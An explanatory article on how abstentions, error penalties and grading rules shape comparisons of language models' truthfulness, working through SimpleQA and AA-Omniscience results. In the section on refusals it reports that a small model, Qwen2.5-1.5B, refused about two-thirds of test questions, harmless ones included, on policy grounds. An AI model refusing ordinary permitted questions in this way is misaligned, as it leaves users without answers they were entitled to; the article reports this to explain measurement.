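# Operating points and full curves in comparing the truthfulness of language models

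## Correct answers, errors, abstentions and the curve they trace

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text and writes replies to prompts. When people ask these models factual questions, some of the answers are false but read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. To measure how often a model hallucinates, they test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare its results with those of other models.

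Comparing the truthfulness of language models is harder than marking an exam because a model can also decline to answer. Its rate of false answers may fall because it has learned more facts, because it has become better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, or because it simply answers fewer questions. A single percentage doesn't distinguish between these causes. Separating them requires a few terms, most of which predate language models.

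### Three outcomes and the rates built on them

A reply to a question with a single right answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, which declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini, one of the company's models, answered 22 percent of questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and abstained on the other 52 percent. Per 1,000 questions, that is 220 correct answers, 260 wrong ones and 520 abstentions, and the basic rates can be calculated from these counts.

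| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of all questions that the model answers | (220 + 260) / 1,000 | 48% |
| Risk: share of the answered questions that it answers wrongly | 260 / 480 | 54.2% |
| Accuracy: share of all questions that it answers correctly | 220 / 1,000 | 22% |
| Error rate: share of all questions that it answers wrongly | 260 / 1,000 | 26% |
| Net score: correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | (220 − 260) / 10 | −4 |

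Coverage is accuracy plus error rate, and risk is error rate divided by coverage, so accuracy and error rate determine everything else in the table. Accuracy is a share of all replies, including abstentions, so when it is 22 percent, the other 78 percent can include abstentions as well as false answers.

"Hallucination rate" has no row because publishers divide the same wrong answers by different totals. OpenAI uses the term to mean error rate, which gives 26 percent. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reports the share of wrong answers "when not refused", which is the same quantity as risk and on these counts is 260 out of 480, or 54.2 percent. *KGHaluBench* (2026) also excludes abstentions from the denominator in one of its two hallucination rates, the one based on whether a reply fits the basic description of its subject. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues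 (2025) divide by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including partly correct answers and abstentions. The example has no partly correct answers, so the rate is 260 out of 780, or 33.3 percent. They use this total to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it cannot give the right one.

These versions can move in different directions. Suppose the model learns some facts and correctly answers 200 questions it used to decline, while its 260 wrong answers stay the same. The error rate remains 26 percent. Risk drops to 260 out of 680, or 38.2 percent. The rate over questions not answered correctly rises to 260 out of 580, or 44.8 percent, although the model has only improved.

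The choice of denominator makes just as large a difference on current leaderboards. Artificial Analysis kept the Omniscience benchmark's denominator in the October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In that edition, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting has an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so its error rate must be about 22 percent. Dividing those errors by the 32 percent of questions that it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69 percent.

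Any score over all questions also assigns a value to an abstention. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the error rate treats it like a correct one, and the net score puts it midway. They point out that withholding answers at random can therefore improve some scores. If a coin toss removes half of the 480 answers, about 110 correct and 130 wrong ones remain. The error rate halves to 13 percent and the net score rises from −4 to −2, but risk stays at 54.2 percent because the coin toss removes the same share of correct and wrong answers. Risk alone would not show that coverage has fallen from 48 to 24 percent, so Zhang and colleagues use coverage and risk together.

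### The bar for answering

The number of abstentions, 520 here, depends on a cut-off as well as on the questions. A model's best answer to a question has some probability of being right, which can be close to 1 (the capital of France), about 1 in 365 (a blind guess at a stranger's birthday), or anything in between. The model answers if that probability reaches the cut-off and abstains otherwise. If the cut-off is low enough, the model answers every question. Raising it removes doubtful answers, including some that are correct.

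C. K. Chow studied this trade-off in character-recognition machines in papers from 1957 and 1970, when abstaining was usually called "rejecting". *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the trade-off the form that most later work uses. It describes a system as a pair of functions, one that produces answers and one that selects which answers to release. Coverage is the average of the selecting function over all inputs, and risk is the average loss on the inputs whose answers are released. Every system can then be plotted as a point with coverage on one axis and risk on the other.

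A single system can occupy many points on that plane. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave each of an image classifier's answers a confidence score and released only the answers above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they varied the threshold while the network and its answers stayed the same. As the threshold fell, coverage rose from 78.6 percent to 89.7 percent and then 97.8 percent, while risk rose from 0.9 percent to 2.6 percent and then 5.7 percent.

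Each such pair of rates is an operating point, and the points for all settings of the bar form the risk-coverage curve, which shows the risk at each level of coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. With a language model, a separate program can apply the bar, as with the image classifier, by scoring each answer and withholding those that score too low. Alternatively, the model itself can decide whether to answer, in a way that depends on its training and prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained to abstain typically yields only one point, which they call its native operating point. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, this point is at 48 percent coverage and 54.2 percent risk, and the rest of the curve can't be determined from the three counts behind it.

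Where the bar ought to stand depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points, the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points, while abstaining earns nothing. Answering pays when the expression is above zero, that is, when p is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so the threshold:

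p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3, and 0.9 for L = 9. This is Chow's rule applied to quiz scoring. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the original rule, which rejects an observation whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below t, with t set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. The paper adds that raising t increases rejections and reduces errors, which is the same movement along the curve as raising L.

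With L = 0 the threshold is also zero, and abstaining never beats a guess. Accuracy-only grading works this way, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found such right-or-wrong grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They propose choosing the threshold t first, stating it in the prompt, and deducting L = t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. (For t = 0.75, their text gives a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) A net score is the case L = 1, so it rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is better than even. But the prompt that Jackson and colleagues used asks models to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer, without giving a number. Each model then has to apply its own threshold for "confident", and part of the difference between two models' scores may come from differences in that threshold.

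The score depends heavily on the penalty L. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's 220 correct and 260 wrong answers add up to −40 points at L = 1, −560 at L = 3 and −2,120 at L = 9, and a model that declined every question would have scored higher each time. But these counts come from one operating point, and the model might well answer fewer questions if its prompt named a penalty of 9, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is worse than a model that always abstains.

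### Calibration and discrimination

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A confidence score can be wrong in two separate ways, which have very different consequences for a comparison.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

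Two hypothetical models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right in a forced-answer run, in which the prompt forbids abstention. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 60 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model B gives every right answer 99 percent and every wrong one 95 percent. It has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration, since the answers it rates at 95 percent are never correct. Both models are then allowed to abstain, and each follows the rule, answering only when its confidence is above t.

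| Error penalty and threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1, t = 0.5 | answers all: +200 | answers all: +200 |
| L = 3, t = 0.75 | abstains on all: 0 | answers all: −600 |
| L = 9, t = 0.9 | abstains on all: 0 | answers all: −3,000 |

Model A is the safer choice under these instructions. But anyone who can set B's confidence threshold by hand will set it at 97 percent, where B answers 600 questions without an error and earns 600 points whatever the penalty. No threshold helps A in this way, because its confidence gives no reason to withhold one answer rather than another. Withholding some of A's answers is equivalent to the earlier coin toss, so its risk stays near 40 percent at every level of coverage.

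B's fault is easier to repair. Rescaling its confidence values while keeping their order changes its calibration but not its risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv similarly argue that selecting answers from a neural network requires a coherent ranking, but the scores need not be true probabilities. Calibration does matter when a prompt includes a confidence threshold, because it then determines the model's operating point on the curve.

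The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a relative of the risk-coverage curve, isolates discrimination. It plots the share of right answers that pass the confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it. The method grew out of signal detection and is now common in medical diagnosis. Model A can do no better than the diagonal, where the two shares are always equal. Model B reaches the ideal corner, where every right answer passes and every wrong one is withheld. Because each share has its own denominator, the ROC curve does not depend on the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The risk-coverage curve does, since its right-hand end, at full coverage, is the share of wrong answers in a forced-answer run. A model can therefore have the lower risk-coverage curve because it gets more answers right, because it discriminates better, or both.

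Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, show that discrimination can change while knowledge stays fixed. They ranked one network's answers by two confidence scores, the network's highest output value and how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60 percent coverage, the error was 10 percent with the output value and more than 20 percent with the variation score.

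### When one model dominates another

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose model P has 60 percent coverage and 20 percent risk, and model Q has 50 percent coverage and 22 percent risk. P dominates Q on these measures because it answers more questions and a smaller share of its answers is wrong. But if the measures are accuracy and error rate over all questions, neither dominates, because P has higher accuracy (48 percent against 39) but also a higher error rate (12 percent against 11). Since the result depends on the measures, a claim of dominance has to name them.

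One risk-coverage curve dominates another if its risk is no higher at any coverage and lower at some. On the chart, it lies below the other curve, though the two may touch in places. If the curves cross, neither dominates, because one model is better for a cautious use that can leave most questions unanswered and the other is better for a use that needs most of them answered.

Comparing two models by their operating points can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by their full curves. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5 percent of the questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. Neither point dominates. But the second model might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. If it did even better than that, and its curve was also below the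 first model's everywhere else, it would be the better model at any bar. Conversely, P beats Q at their native points, but Q's curve could still dip below P's at 20 percent coverage. On a finite set of questions, either gap could be noise unless a statistical test rules that out.

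## How a single score can rank two models in the wrong order

In the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA. They used two prompts. One stated no scoring rule, so each model could answer or decline. The other, the forced-answer run, told the models always to answer. The first two columns of figures below are their results, and the rest are calculated from those two.

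| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Wrong share of replies that were not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 36.8% | 56.5% | 24.8% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 97.4% | 78.9% | 96.7% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 98.5% | 77.9% | 98.1% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% | 79.7% | 99.4% | −59.1 |

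### One pair of models, two rankings

With no rule stated, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. In the forced-answer run, GPT-5-mini's accuracy is 1.6 points higher, although the models themselves are unchanged. Nearly all of the shift comes from GPT-5-mini, which declined 63.2 percent of the questions when no rule was stated. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points when it had to answer almost all of them. o4-mini was already answering 97.4 percent, so its accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

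Accuracy under the first prompt gives the wrong order for which model can answer more questions correctly, because one model guessed at nearly every question and the other left most questions unanswered. The forced-answer run is a fairer test of this, although a lead of 1.6 points is small enough to need a statistical test.

Risk ranks the two models correctly in both runs, but the gap between them is 22.3 points with no rule stated and 1.8 points in the forced-answer run. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that GPT-5-mini knows far more than o4-mini, when the two are nearly equal.

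The 22-point difference is still real. If GPT-5-mini had abstained at random, its risk would have stayed near 78 percent. Its risk was 56.5 percent, so it tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. The forced-answer run confirms this, provided that the instruction changed only whether the model answered and not how well. That run produced 61.7 more answers per 100 questions but only 5.8 more correct ones. About 9 percent of the extra answers were therefore correct, compared with 43 percent of the answers GPT-5-mini gave when it could abstain.

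These figures don't show whether o4-mini would do better or worse than GPT-5-mini at the same coverage. Suppose a separate program withheld o4-mini's least confident answers until its coverage also fell to 36.8 percent. If confidence perfectly separated correct answers from wrong ones, all 20.6 correct answers per 100 questions would remain, and risk would be 44 percent. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, risk would stay at 79 percent. GPT-5-mini's risk, 56.5 percent, lies between the two.

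The share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct changes the most. For GPT-5-mini, it rises from 25 percent with no rule stated to 98 percent in the forced-answer run. The model usually admits ignorance under the first prompt and almost never does under the second, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model. A prompt that states a threshold may well produce a different rate again.

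OpenAI's announcement of the original paper includes a separate SimpleQA comparison with a similar pattern. It reports that o4-mini got 24 percent of questions right, got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. OpenAI attributes the difference to guessing, which raises both accuracy and errors. That is plausible, but the comparison does not include a run in which the models had to answer every question, so o4-mini's two-point lead in accuracy could equally reflect a small difference in knowledge.

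### What each score pays for an abstention

These reversals happen because every score over all questions puts a price on silence. The price is easiest to see on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct one is worth 1. Let c, w and a be the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which add up to 1. With an error penalty of L, the score is

c − L × w = c − L × (1 − c − a) = (1 + L) × c + L × a − L.

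Adding L and then dividing by 1 + L does the same thing to every model's score, so the ranking stays as it was. What remains is

c + a × L / (1 + L).

An abstention is therefore worth L / (1 + L) of a correct answer, which is also the threshold t from Chow's rule.

The three valuations that Zhang and colleagues describe are special cases of the formula, which gives 0 for accuracy (L = 0), 1/2 for the net score (L = 1), and a value close to 1 when L is very large, where models rank as they would by error rate. The formula also covers the values of L in between.

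It also gives the penalty at which two models change places. For the SimpleQA results with no rule stated, the scores are equal when

16.0 − 20.8 × L = 20.6 − 76.8 × L

56.0 × L = 4.6

L ≈ 0.08.

Below that penalty o4-mini ranks first, and above it GPT-5-mini does. The equivalent credit for an abstention is 0.076 of a correct answer, because o4-mini gave 60.6 more answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini and had 4.6 more correct ones, which is 7.6 percent of the extra answers. Its lead on accuracy therefore matters only to someone for whom a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a correct one does good, which might be true in a pub quiz but not when looking up a drug dose.

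The break-even penalty is the difference in correct answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. In OpenAI's separate comparison, it is 2 / 49, or about 0.04. The forced-answer run has no break-even penalty because GPT-5-mini has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it ranks first whatever the penalty for an error.

The break-even penalty can also be high. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, the cautious model answers 5 percent of questions, getting 4.95 percent of all questions right and 0.05 percent wrong. The other model answers 80 percent, getting 72 percent of all questions right and 8 percent wrong. They tie at L = 67.05 / 7.95, or about 8.4. At a penalty of 3, the model that answers more scores 48 and the cautious model scores 4.8. At a penalty of 9, the model that answers more scores 0 and the cautious model scores 4.5.

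A penalty of 9 is plausible in medicine or law, so the choice of L determines how the two operating points rank here.

Two of the rates in the SimpleQA table have no fixed weighting of this kind. Risk leaves out abstentions. The other rate, the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct, improves when a model abstains instead of answering correctly. Suppose GPT-5-mini, with no rule stated, had also declined 10 of the 16 questions per 100 that it got right. This rate would improve from 24.8 to 22.1 percent because the extra abstentions enlarge its denominator, but accuracy would drop to 6 percent and risk would rise to 78 percent.

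### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience reports that last rate as its hallucination rate, alongside accuracy and a net score. The benchmark is useful for comparing the three measures because it covers many current models and was designed with abstention in mind.

The original edition has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used an agent running on GPT-5 to write them from authoritative sources. The agent then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on the text of one source. For instance, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to ask which 2020 Privy Council case did so. Each question calls for a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The questions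 are meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer, and the developers tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure.

The penalty for abstaining hardly matters on an easy benchmark, where most replies are correct. It matters more on this one because most models at launch got well under half of the questions right, so their ranking depended heavily on whether they abstained or answered wrongly on the rest.

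Models get no search tools or reference material. The prompt names the topic, asks for only the answer, and tells the model to be clear if it does not know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt sets no confidence threshold for answering, so each model applies its own.

A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Partly correct answers and abstentions both count as zero in the net score, which the first edition called the Omniscience Index.

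Jackson and colleagues point out one weakness of this score, which is that a model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested. They considered this rare in practice, since the model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42 percent, and the next lowest attempted 65 percent. They also suggested that a later edition could reduce the penalty to 0.5, so that a model that answers everything and gets half right would score 25 instead of 0.

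The smaller penalty would reduce the value of an abstention from a half to a third of a correct answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. Most of the models scored below zero because they gave more wrong answers than right ones, and a person who loses as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer would be better off without those models' answers.

In October 2026 a revised edition, version 1.1, replaced the original. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Scores from the two editions are not directly comparable, but the leaderboard shows the same split at three dates over a year.

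| Date and edition | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| September 2026, original | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Early November 2026, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

In each row, a different model leads on each of the three scores. The top row comes from the launch results of Jackson and colleagues, and the most recent row comes from Artificial Analysis. The most recent row does not include models released later in November, such as Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

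The published scores are enough to calculate how close the top two models are. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If c is its accuracy, then c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 59 percent and its error rate is about 5 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 percent right and about 22 percent wrong. The break-even penalty is the gap in accuracy divided by the gap in error rate, which is roughly 9.4 / 17.4, or 0.54.

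With the published penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 8 points. With the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Claude Fable 5.1 would have about 57 points and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56, a gap too small to rank them using rounded figures. A reader who thinks an error should lose a quarter as many points as a correct answer gains should prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, but its accuracy was at most about 49 percent, far below Claude Fable 5.1's 68 percent. This limit follows from its hallucination rate and its net score, which is not among the top three and so can be no higher than 46. It gave wrong answers to only about 2 or 3 in 100 questions, but to do so it left unanswered at least some questions that other models got right. The leaderboard can't show how many of those it could have answered.

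### The small model with the lowest hallucination rate

MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, is the strangest entry in the table. Its hallucination rate on the September 2026 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues is 1 percent, and the next lowest is 12 percent. It has one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so it is small enough to run on a phone.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives the model a net score of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1 percent. The hallucination rate means that the model answered about 1 question in 100 wrongly. Given the net score, and allowing for rounding, it can have answered at most 1 in 100 correctly. The model declined nearly every question, a case Jackson and colleagues had thought rare.

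A user asked on the model page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* whether the result was a mistake, since it put a tiny model ahead of the largest ones. The developers replied that many of the questions are beyond a model of this size, and that a model can get a low rate by refusing often, even if it cannot retrieve the facts. They had left the result out of their own description of the model for that reason, and they advised reading it together with answer rate and accuracy.

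Artificial Analysis called abstaining "the more honest posture", which is partly fair. Other models under two billion parameters had net scores between −70 and −89. A model with −89 can have at most 5.5 percent correct, because the correct and wrong shares can't add up to more than 100, so nearly all of its replies were false. MiniCPM5-1B scores better than that model at any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.06. But a program that printed "I don't know" to every question would have done slightly better than MiniCPM5-1B, with a net score of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0, so the result is no evidence that MiniCPM5-1B can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

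The larger MiniCPM5-2B answers enough questions to allow a fuller comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model attempted 29 percent of the questions and answered 8 percent of the total correctly, with a hallucination rate of 22 percent and a net score of −12. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent correctly and had a net score of 43 on the same edition.

| Measure, original edition | MiniCPM5-2B | Claude Fable 5.1 |
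|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 67% |
| Error rate | about 20% | about 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 22% | about 73% |
| Risk | about 70% | about 26% |

MiniCPM5-2B, the smaller model, looks more than three times as truthful as Claude Fable 5.1 by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. But about 70 percent of the answers MiniCPM5-2B gives are false, against 26 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. The two measures disagree partly because the hallucination rate depends on how much a model knows. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to get 33 right and answered 24 of those wrongly, while MiniCPM5-2B failed to get 92 right and answered 20 wrongly. The error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions, also puts MiniCPM5-2B slightly ahead. A points system would rank it first only if a wrong answer lost at least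 ten times as many points as a correct one earned.

The hallucination rate also counts toward the more prominent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models. The Index gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to one minus the hallucination rate. A program that declined every question would earn all 5 points, out of the Index's 100, for the second component.

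## Grading answers, refusals and hedges the same way for every model

The counts behind accuracy, risk and net score come from a grader. This is usually another language model, which reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a letter that stands for the grade. Most replies are easy to grade, but doubtful ones need a rule, and that rule partly determines each model's operating point.

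When a grader changes the grade of a reply, the rates move as follows.

| Change of grade | Coverage | Risk | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to abstention | falls | falls | same | falls |
| Wrong to correct | same | falls | rises | falls |
| Correct to abstention | falls | rises | falls | same |

Some models hedge, round or refuse more often than others, so the same grading rule can change two models' scores by different amounts, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

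### Hedged, vague and partial answers

The original grading instructions for SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), permit hedging as long as the reply contains the full reference answer. The grade for a reply such as "I think it is X, but I am not sure" therefore depends only on whether X is right.

A reply with several candidates is harder to grade. In one example from SimpleQA's grading instructions, a reply that suggests different pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, including the right pair, counts as wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions, counts the same reply as an abstention because it never commits to one candidate. This change lowers both coverage and risk for a model that often lists possibilities.

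Jackson and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it states that the model does not know the answer, even if a guess follows. In their example, the reply states that the model does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as an abstention even though Ginet is the reference answer. Their rule does not specify whether "I am not sure" counts as "I do not know". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses a grader that ignores hedging language and treats even a random guess as an attempt. A model that adds disclaimers to its guesses would therefore have higher coverage under this grader than under Jackson and colleagues' rule.

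Papers differ in how they grade true answers that are too vague. Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partly correct when the reference answer is 24.8, but "1.5" as wrong when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. Haas and colleagues treat "more than 50k" as an abstention when a paper has 120,000 citations, because the reply neither confirms nor contradicts that number. In *Cortex* (2026), an incomplete answer counts as wrong, while one too vague to make a factual claim counts as an abstention. Under that rule, a model can sometimes avoid an error by giving less information.

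Admitting ignorance can also change the grade of a partial answer. Haas and colleagues grade an answer that names only one of Obama's two daughters as wrong, but they count it as an abstention if the model adds that it isn't sure about the other.

AA-Omniscience grades partly correct answers separately, which avoids forcing them into a category that doesn't fit. But coverage then no longer equals accuracy plus error rate, so anyone who calculates risk from such results has to state whether partly correct answers count as answered. The boundary of the grade is also unclear. In the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference answer of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct for 28 million because it gives too much detail.

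Graders that require exact numbers can also reject answers that are nearly right. SimpleQA originally required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. One model put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532, and the grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an acceptable range for each question. The range was about 1 percent either way for medium-sized quantities and 5 percent for very large ones, but small counts still had to match exactly. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct, from 56.5 to 58.4.

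### Credit for a less specific answer

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give vaguer answers credit for the information they keep. Their method, selective abstraction, splits a long reply, such as a biography, into single claims and prompts the model to rate its confidence in each. It then replaces any claim below a confidence threshold with the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does.

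They measure information by how far a claim narrows the possibilities. If N people exist in a database and n of them fit the claim, then

information = 1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. A model that replaces "London" with "England" keeps about 70 percent of the information, while one that omits the claim keeps none.

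Coverage here is the share of the original information that the revised reply retains, and risk is the share of the reply's claims that a fact-checking program cannot support. For biographies by GPT-5.2, Goren and colleagues found that making uncertain claims vaguer gave an AURC of 0.075, compared with 0.116 for deleting them. These curves don't belong on the same chart as curves that define coverage as the share of questions answered. The information values also depend on which people have Wikidata entries.

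### Refusals, substitute models and unfinished replies

A model may also decline to answer because it treats a question as unsafe. Such a policy refusal leaves the question unanswered, but it isn't evidence that the model detected a gap in its knowledge.

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates admissions of ignorance from policy refusals by requiring a structured reply. The model must first label its reply as an answer, an admission that it does not know or a policy refusal, and then give its confidence, a short answer and a reason code. Replies that the grading program cannot read, such as empty ones, go into a fourth category. About a fifth of the questions have no supported answer, and on these only an admission of ignorance earns credit.

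The distinction between refusing and admitting ignorance matters most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered 148 of the 1,080 test questions, admitted ignorance on 207 and refused 725, including harmless ones, on policy grounds (counts calculated from the published rates). If the grader had merged refusals with admissions of ignorance, the model would have seemed to recognize its limits on 86 percent of the questions instead of 19 percent. When a different prompt asked only for its best short answer, its overall score rose from 15.7 to 23.4 percent, although that prompt discouraged abstention even where it was the right reply. The model could probably have answered many of the questions it refused.

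If policy refusals count as abstentions, they lower coverage and leave risk unchanged. If they count as wrong answers, they raise both risk and the error rate. Dropping the refused questions would mean grading each model on a different set of questions. The choice can also be made by default. In Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a refusal typically scores zero, like a genuine failure, unless the user turns on an option that flags it.

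Sometimes a second model answers the questions that the first one refuses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate programs screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, evaluators could accept a refusal on a flagged prompt or send the prompt to a weaker fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It came second with 93.18 percent when the fallback was used, and 94th with 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the run with the fallback.

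Artificial Analysis (2026) also used the fallback when it scored Claude Fable 5. Its current AA-Omniscience leaderboard labels the top Claude entries "Default Fallback", so those scores may include answers from another model. Including these answers is reasonable for someone choosing a service, since users receive them too. In a comparison of the models themselves, they should count as policy refusals.

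Empty and cut-off replies can distort a comparison. Jackson and colleagues count an empty reply as an abstention, whereas Meng and colleagues give it no credit. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short questions. The prompt stated a threshold of 0.75, which implies an error penalty of 3. All 12 versions averaged between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question. An unfinished training version of SmolLM3, one of the four models, scored +0.16, but it hit the length limit on 99 percent of its replies, and the grader counted many of the fragments as abstentions.

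OLMo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, failed to finish 17 percent of its replies. Moon coded the unfinished replies as abstentions, which gave the model a score of −0.43. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the score to −0.94.

### How well graders agree with human labels

Even a clear rule requires a grader that can apply it. Moon compared three graders. Two were language models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, that followed the SimpleQA instructions. The third was a string-matching program that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence and, if it found none, searched the reply for the right answer.

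To check the grading, Moon labelled 300 replies by hand without seeing which model wrote each one or how the graders had marked it. A Claude model labelled the same replies separately, and Moon settled the eight disagreements. The sample included 60 replies chosen because Qwen3-30B and string matching had graded them differently.

| Grader | Agreement on 240 random replies | Agreement on the 60 disputed replies |
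|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| String matching | 83.8% | 10.0% |

String matching did badly partly because models often decline without using an expected phrase. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model replies that a television show never states how many years a character worked in his department, only that it was a long time. A person would probably call this an abstention, but a program looking for "I don't know" would count it as a wrong answer. In Moon's main test, 12.7 percent of replies had an explicit abstention in the first sentence. Another 7.7 percent did not, but Qwen3-30B classified them as abstentions.

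Qwen3-30B counted 20 percent of replies from the reasoning model RL-Zero General as abstentions, while string matching counted 1 percent. RL-Zero General's coverage was therefore 80 or 99 percent, depending on the grader. The model never marks where its reasoning ends, so both graders had to process the whole transcript. Moon did not determine which figure was closer to the truth.

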